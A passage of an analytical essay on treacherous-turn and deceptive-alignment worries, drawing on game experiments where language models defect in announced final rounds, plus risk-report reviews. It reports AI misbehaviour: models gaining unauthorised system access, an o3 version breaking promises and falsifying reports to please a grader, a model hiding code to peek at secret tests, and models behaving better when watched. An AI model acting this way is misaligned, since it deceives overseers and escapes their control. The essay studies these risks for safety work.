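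A second objection is that it is unclear why training would produce far-sighted hidden aims. Training usually scores a system on one task at a time, which gives the system no obvious reason to care about anything that happens after its parameters next change. Hubinger and colleagues concede that they don't know when training would encourage such aims, but they think it is most likely when actions in one task have lasting effects on the next, so that good performance requires planning across tasks. Longer tasks alone don't show that a system has such aims, since it can plan for days within a task and be indifferent to what follows, although a habit of planning ahead might extend beyond the task.

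If a system has bad aims but no concern for the future, its V is 0 and it takes every gain as soon as it can. That can do serious harm, but the behaviour is visible, so developers can respond with training. Some recent misbehaviour looks more like this than like patience. In the summer of 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A system waiting for a decisive opportunity would have had little reason to draw attention to itself like this.

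Although the theory predicts good behaviour right up to the turn, observers can test it by looking for failed attempts. Abilities usually develop unevenly, so some systems should be able to form the plan before they can carry it out well. They would misjudge q or pick a poor moment, and people would catch them. A long series of increasingly capable models with no failed attempts would therefore be some evidence against the theory, though weaker evidence if their training had also taught them better timing.

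### A judgement that rests on capability

Developers have to make decisions before anyone settles these questions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Some of its claims concern the models' capabilities, including one that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In the notation above, these are claims that models can't find a large G or a small q. Other claims concern the models' motives, including one that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. These amount to saying that models wouldn't take advantage of a large G or a small q if they found one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on it, notes that the company had rated the same risk "very low" in its previous report.

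METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good aims into the models, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

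Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts of it, but did neither. Even so, the reason they gave matters more than the word "low". If models are safe because they can't yet gain from a betrayal, their good behaviour so far resembles that of the agent that never saw a G above 5, and is little evidence of what a more capable model would do with a better opportunity.

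This kind of judgement also has to be made again for each new model. A year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had agreed that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk, partly because its capabilities were limited. By November 2026 the margin was narrowing in at least one area. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

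## How language models play when the last round is announced

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in text. A researcher describes the payoffs, lists the moves so far and asks for the next one. The researcher can also tell the model the exact number of rounds, then check whether a model that has cooperated for nine rounds defects in the tenth and final one. This is a small, harmless test of the worry behind the treacherous-turn argument.

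### Ten rounds, stated in advance

The broadest of these experiments, published by Affonso in April 2026, tested 25 models from seven developers. Affonso told each model in the prompt that it would play ten rounds with the same player, and which round it was in. Neutral letters such as J and F stood for the two moves. The payoffs in the standard version were 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, so g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5.

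The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, as a percentage. Google makes the Gemini models, OpenAI the GPT models and Anthropic the Claude models.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 67.2 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 44.6 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 66.2 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 66.7 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
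| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 69.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 70.8 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 68.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro shows the end-game effect in an extreme form. It cooperated in round 9 in 33 of its 61 games, but never in round 10, the last round. People's cooperation also collapses in the last round, but rarely to zero.

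Affonso compares this pattern to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a player builds up trust and exploits it at the end, but a simpler explanation is enough. Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed computer strategies, and against tit-for-tat or grim trigger the highest-scoring plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Finding that plan requires recognizing that nobody can punish a player after round 10, but it doesn't require further backward induction or reasoning about the partner's beliefs.

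The percentages also combine ten different games. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the others include contributing to a common fund and splitting a restaurant bill. In one game, players decide whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. Neither choice is always better, so backward induction doesn't predict zero cooperation in that game.

### Does Claude Opus 4.6 cooperate for its own sake?

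Affonso suggests that models such as Claude Opus 4.6 treat cooperation as a "terminal value", something worth doing for its own sake. The evidence is that Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, down from 100% in round 1.

Most of that decline came in round 2, though, and none in round 10, so the announced ending didn't cause it. Opus 4.6 cooperated in all 72 of its games in round 1, 51 in round 2, 40 in round 9 and 41 in round 10.

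Retaliation is the likely cause of the defections in round 2. The nine most advanced models each played a single game against each fixed strategy. Of the 13 strategies used in the prisoner's dilemma, three always defect in round 1 and a fourth chooses at random. A model that copied its partner's last move would therefore defect in round 2 of about 27% of these games. Opus 4.6 defected in 29%, counting all ten games. Over the whole experiment, it cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected.

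If Opus 4.6 responded the same way in round 10, its 57% cooperation rate would mean that about 59% of its partners had cooperated in round 9. That is plausible because the fixed strategies included grim trigger and always defecting.

So retaliation can explain why the figure was only 57%, but not why it wasn't lower. A player who cared only about points, and understood that this was the last round, would have defected against everyone. Either Opus 4.6 was willing to cooperate with cooperators to the end, like some people in the experiments by Reuben and Suetens, or it didn't use the fact that the game was ending. Affonso says the experiment can't rule out the second possibility.

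The models' written explanations don't settle the matter either. Those from Anthropic's models mention fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other developers' models do, even in the last round. But the paper's own illustration of Opus 4.6 has it cooperating after a defection because this benefits both players "in the long run", which is an instrumental reason. (It's also an unusual case, given how rarely Opus 4.6 cooperated after a defection.)

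Affonso also reports that in the standard prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's most advanced models cooperated in every round with a partner programmed always to cooperate. They did so even in round 10, when defecting would have raised their score without penalty, which is better evidence of willing cooperation than the 57%. But this evidence comes from one game per model, and a model that ignored the round number would have done the same.

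A researcher could easily run a sharper test by showing a model the same nine rounds of mutual cooperation twice, saying in one case that round 10 is the last and in the other that ten more rounds will follow. This is nearly impossible with people, because they remember the first time. If the model cooperated equally often in both cases, the researcher could ask it what it would gain by defecting, to check that it had understood.

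Some of the paper's totals don't agree. It reports 51,906 trials overall, but 54,560 in one part of the experiment and about 3,300 in the other. The counts for individual models add up to 51,906, so the larger figure may be the number planned. According to one note, the end-game analysis used between 7 and 20 games per model, but a table lists between 56 and 616. The table's figures add up to the stated total of 7,668 games, so the note is probably wrong. These discrepancies don't change the sharp contrast between Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6, but the results for each advanced model rest on fewer than a hundred games.

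### Ignoring the end, and ignoring the future

At least one model seems to keep cooperating in the last round because it doesn't use the round number. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested the Qwen 2.5 family of models in groups of four. Each member receives 20 tokens a round and can put any number of them into a common fund, which returns 0.4 tokens to every member for each token put in. A member therefore loses 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, while the other three gain 1.2 in total.

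The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave a chance of another round than when it gave a fixed number of rounds. But when the prompt identified the current round as the last, the model kept contributing as before at all but one level of randomness in its answers. People playing this game reduce their contributions by about 0.9 tokens a round.

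Teo concludes that the model has learned a general association between open-ended relationships and cooperation, and doesn't work out what a particular ending implies. The paper is a working draft about one family of fairly small models, and Teo suggests larger models may be capable of backward induction. Still, the draft shows that steady cooperation through the last round needn't come from an attachment to cooperating.

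GPT-5 Nano, by contrast, almost never cooperated. Full backward induction recommends this, but a player who ignored the future would make the same moves, so the moves alone don't show which explanation is right. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of short-sightedness in Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. In one thirty-round game, the model calculated that cooperating would earn 3p points and defecting 4p + 1, where p is the chance that its partner would cooperate, and so it defected. The calculation is right for a single round, but it leaves out how defecting could affect the rounds that follow.

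Jung and colleagues then added a one-sentence reminder to the prompt that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total. Qwen3-8B had cooperated 53 percentage points more often with generous partners than with exploitative ones, and with the reminder this gap was 80 points. In separate ten-round matches, a similar reminder made a reasoning model cooperate more and start defecting later. A model that defects from the start may therefore only need to be told to consider future rounds, which would make it more cooperative in the early rounds but perhaps not in the last.

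The small models in this study often switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting, or defected early for no clear reason, whereas experienced people cooperate and then stop. Jung and colleagues therefore warn that the round of first defection is a poor guide to whether cooperation is unravelling. Embrey and colleagues had the same difficulty with students who were new to the game.

### Random and hidden endings

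*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested whether models cooperate less when later rounds are less likely. In its tournaments, every match had a fixed chance of ending after each round. The payoffs were the same as in the standard game above, so cooperation between selfish players requires δ to be at least 0.5.

| Chance that the match ends after a round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o-mini cooperates |
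|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash played as a selfish player should in theory. GPT-4o-mini cooperated most when it had the least to gain from cooperating. Strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase of the tournament. When matches had a 75% chance of ending, GPT-4o-mini had disappeared by the third of five phases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with 16 of the 24 places.

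Retaliation can't explain Gemini's fall to 2% cooperation. When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, about three quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before a model has seen its partner do anything. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. Their prompt also told the models to maximise their total score, so Gemini may have defected because it follows instructions well, and its defection is weak evidence of what it would do without that instruction.

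Gemini's reasoning wasn't always sound. In one match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, it gave that chance as a reason to put short-term points first. But with these payoffs, a 75% chance of continuing is enough to make cooperation worthwhile with a partner who reciprocates.

Other models respond to the wording of an ending more than to its meaning. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six older models in a replication of Dal Bó's experiment with random and fixed endings. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices over whole games.

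| What players know about the end | People | Six models, average |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10 | 16 |
| 0% chance of another round | 9 | 33 |
| Exactly two rounds | 10 | 21 |
| 50% chance of another round | 27 | 38 |
| Exactly four rounds | 21 | 24 |
| 75% chance of another round | 38 | 38 |

The first two rows describe the same game. People treated them alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a chance of continuing, even though that chance was zero. Claude 3.5's cooperation rate rose from 37.5% to 100%. Raising the chance from 0% to 75% made people cooperate about four times as often but hardly affected the models. These models seem to have learned to associate repetition with cooperation without learning the reasoning that connects the two.

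Some experiments provide no evidence about announced endings because the models didn't know when the game would end. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), for example, limits the game to ten periods but tells the models only that the number of periods is unknown.

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier study of seven models. That study had compared the models' cooperation with the prediction that players who know which round is last will defect in every round. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the number of the current round, so the models weren't told which round was last.

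The audit also removed an apparent decline in cooperation. The software had cut off replies after 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). Some models used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, which the software recorded as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. In the original data, cooperation seemed to fall to 76%. Among real replies, it was about 95% at the start and about 90% in the last five rounds. Affonso allowed longer replies and left out the unreadable ones, which were less than 1% of the total, so this kind of error is unlikely to explain the Gemini models' sudden defections in round 10.

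### When the audience matters

Announcing the last round removes the future rewards of good behaviour, and so does making a choice anonymous. Jung and colleagues had models play single rounds, telling them either that future opponents would see their choice or that nobody would. Models that reason before answering cooperated about 12 percentage points more often when the choice was public, and the other models about 4 points more often. When the choice was private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the best reputations than against those with slightly worse ones.

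The grader, the automated process that scores answers, is the most important audience for a model in training. As with deceptive alignment, developers can't tell from good behaviour in training whether a model pursues their goals or only the grader's approval. Asking the model or describing a grader in the prompt may not help, because the model may recognise the question as a test.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and company leaders who want honesty, while the other copy's documents described the reverse.

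Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. Keeping the promise meant failing the task. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
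|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The later model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted, although the 9% alone would make it seem fairly honest. In both cases, it mostly went against what it believed the leadership wanted. The same thing happened in a second task, which tempted the models to falsify reports.

Højmark and colleagues also varied beliefs about harmless coding style choices. On average across 14 tests, the later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear in some tests and doubtful in others. To check the method, they trained three other models, each to please a known party, and tried to identify that party. The method worked well for the models trained to please the grader or the leadership, but less well for the one trained to please users.

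The experiment addresses why a model behaves well more directly than the games do, but it has no last round, because it changed what the grader rewarded without removing the grader. A model might want approval for itself or as a way to protect some other aim, and the method can't distinguish the two. Højmark and colleagues note that a model protecting another aim would have no reason to keep pleasing graders who could no longer affect that aim. Their results don't show that the o3 versions had such an aim.

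### From points to real consequences

A model that defects in round 10 gains two points on a scoreboard and harms nobody. It may be solving the game as a puzzle, for which the textbook answer is to defect. With real stakes, Gemini 3 Pro might never betray a customer on the last day of a contract, and Opus 4.6 might do so if the gain were large enough. Affonso planned to repeat the games with cover stories and different stated goals but didn't do so at scale, and lists real economic stakes as untested.

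Rewording the prompt alone can greatly change the result. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same incentives in a bluffing game in three ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time under all three. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time when the prompt presented the game as a story about claims and challenges, and about two thirds of the time when the prompt stated the rules more drily. A single set of prompts therefore can't establish how a model behaves in general.

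The games are better evidence of ability. Gemini 3 Pro can evidently keep track of a deadline, cooperate until it arrives and stop at the most profitable moment, without the experimenter training it to do so. An agent would need that skill to exploit a real last round. But a model that doesn't defect in a game may also have the skill and not use it.

Results also go out of date quickly. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o-mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, both small OpenAI models, but rose from 8% to 57% between versions 2.0 and 3 of Google's Flash models. A company that replaced one of these models with its successor could see a very different level of cooperation. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro are likewise a weak guide to models released since the middle of 2026.

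Evidence about some of those newer models comes from training and testing, where the score matters more than points in a game. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. They also cite METR's tests, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained. METR detected more cheating by that model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.
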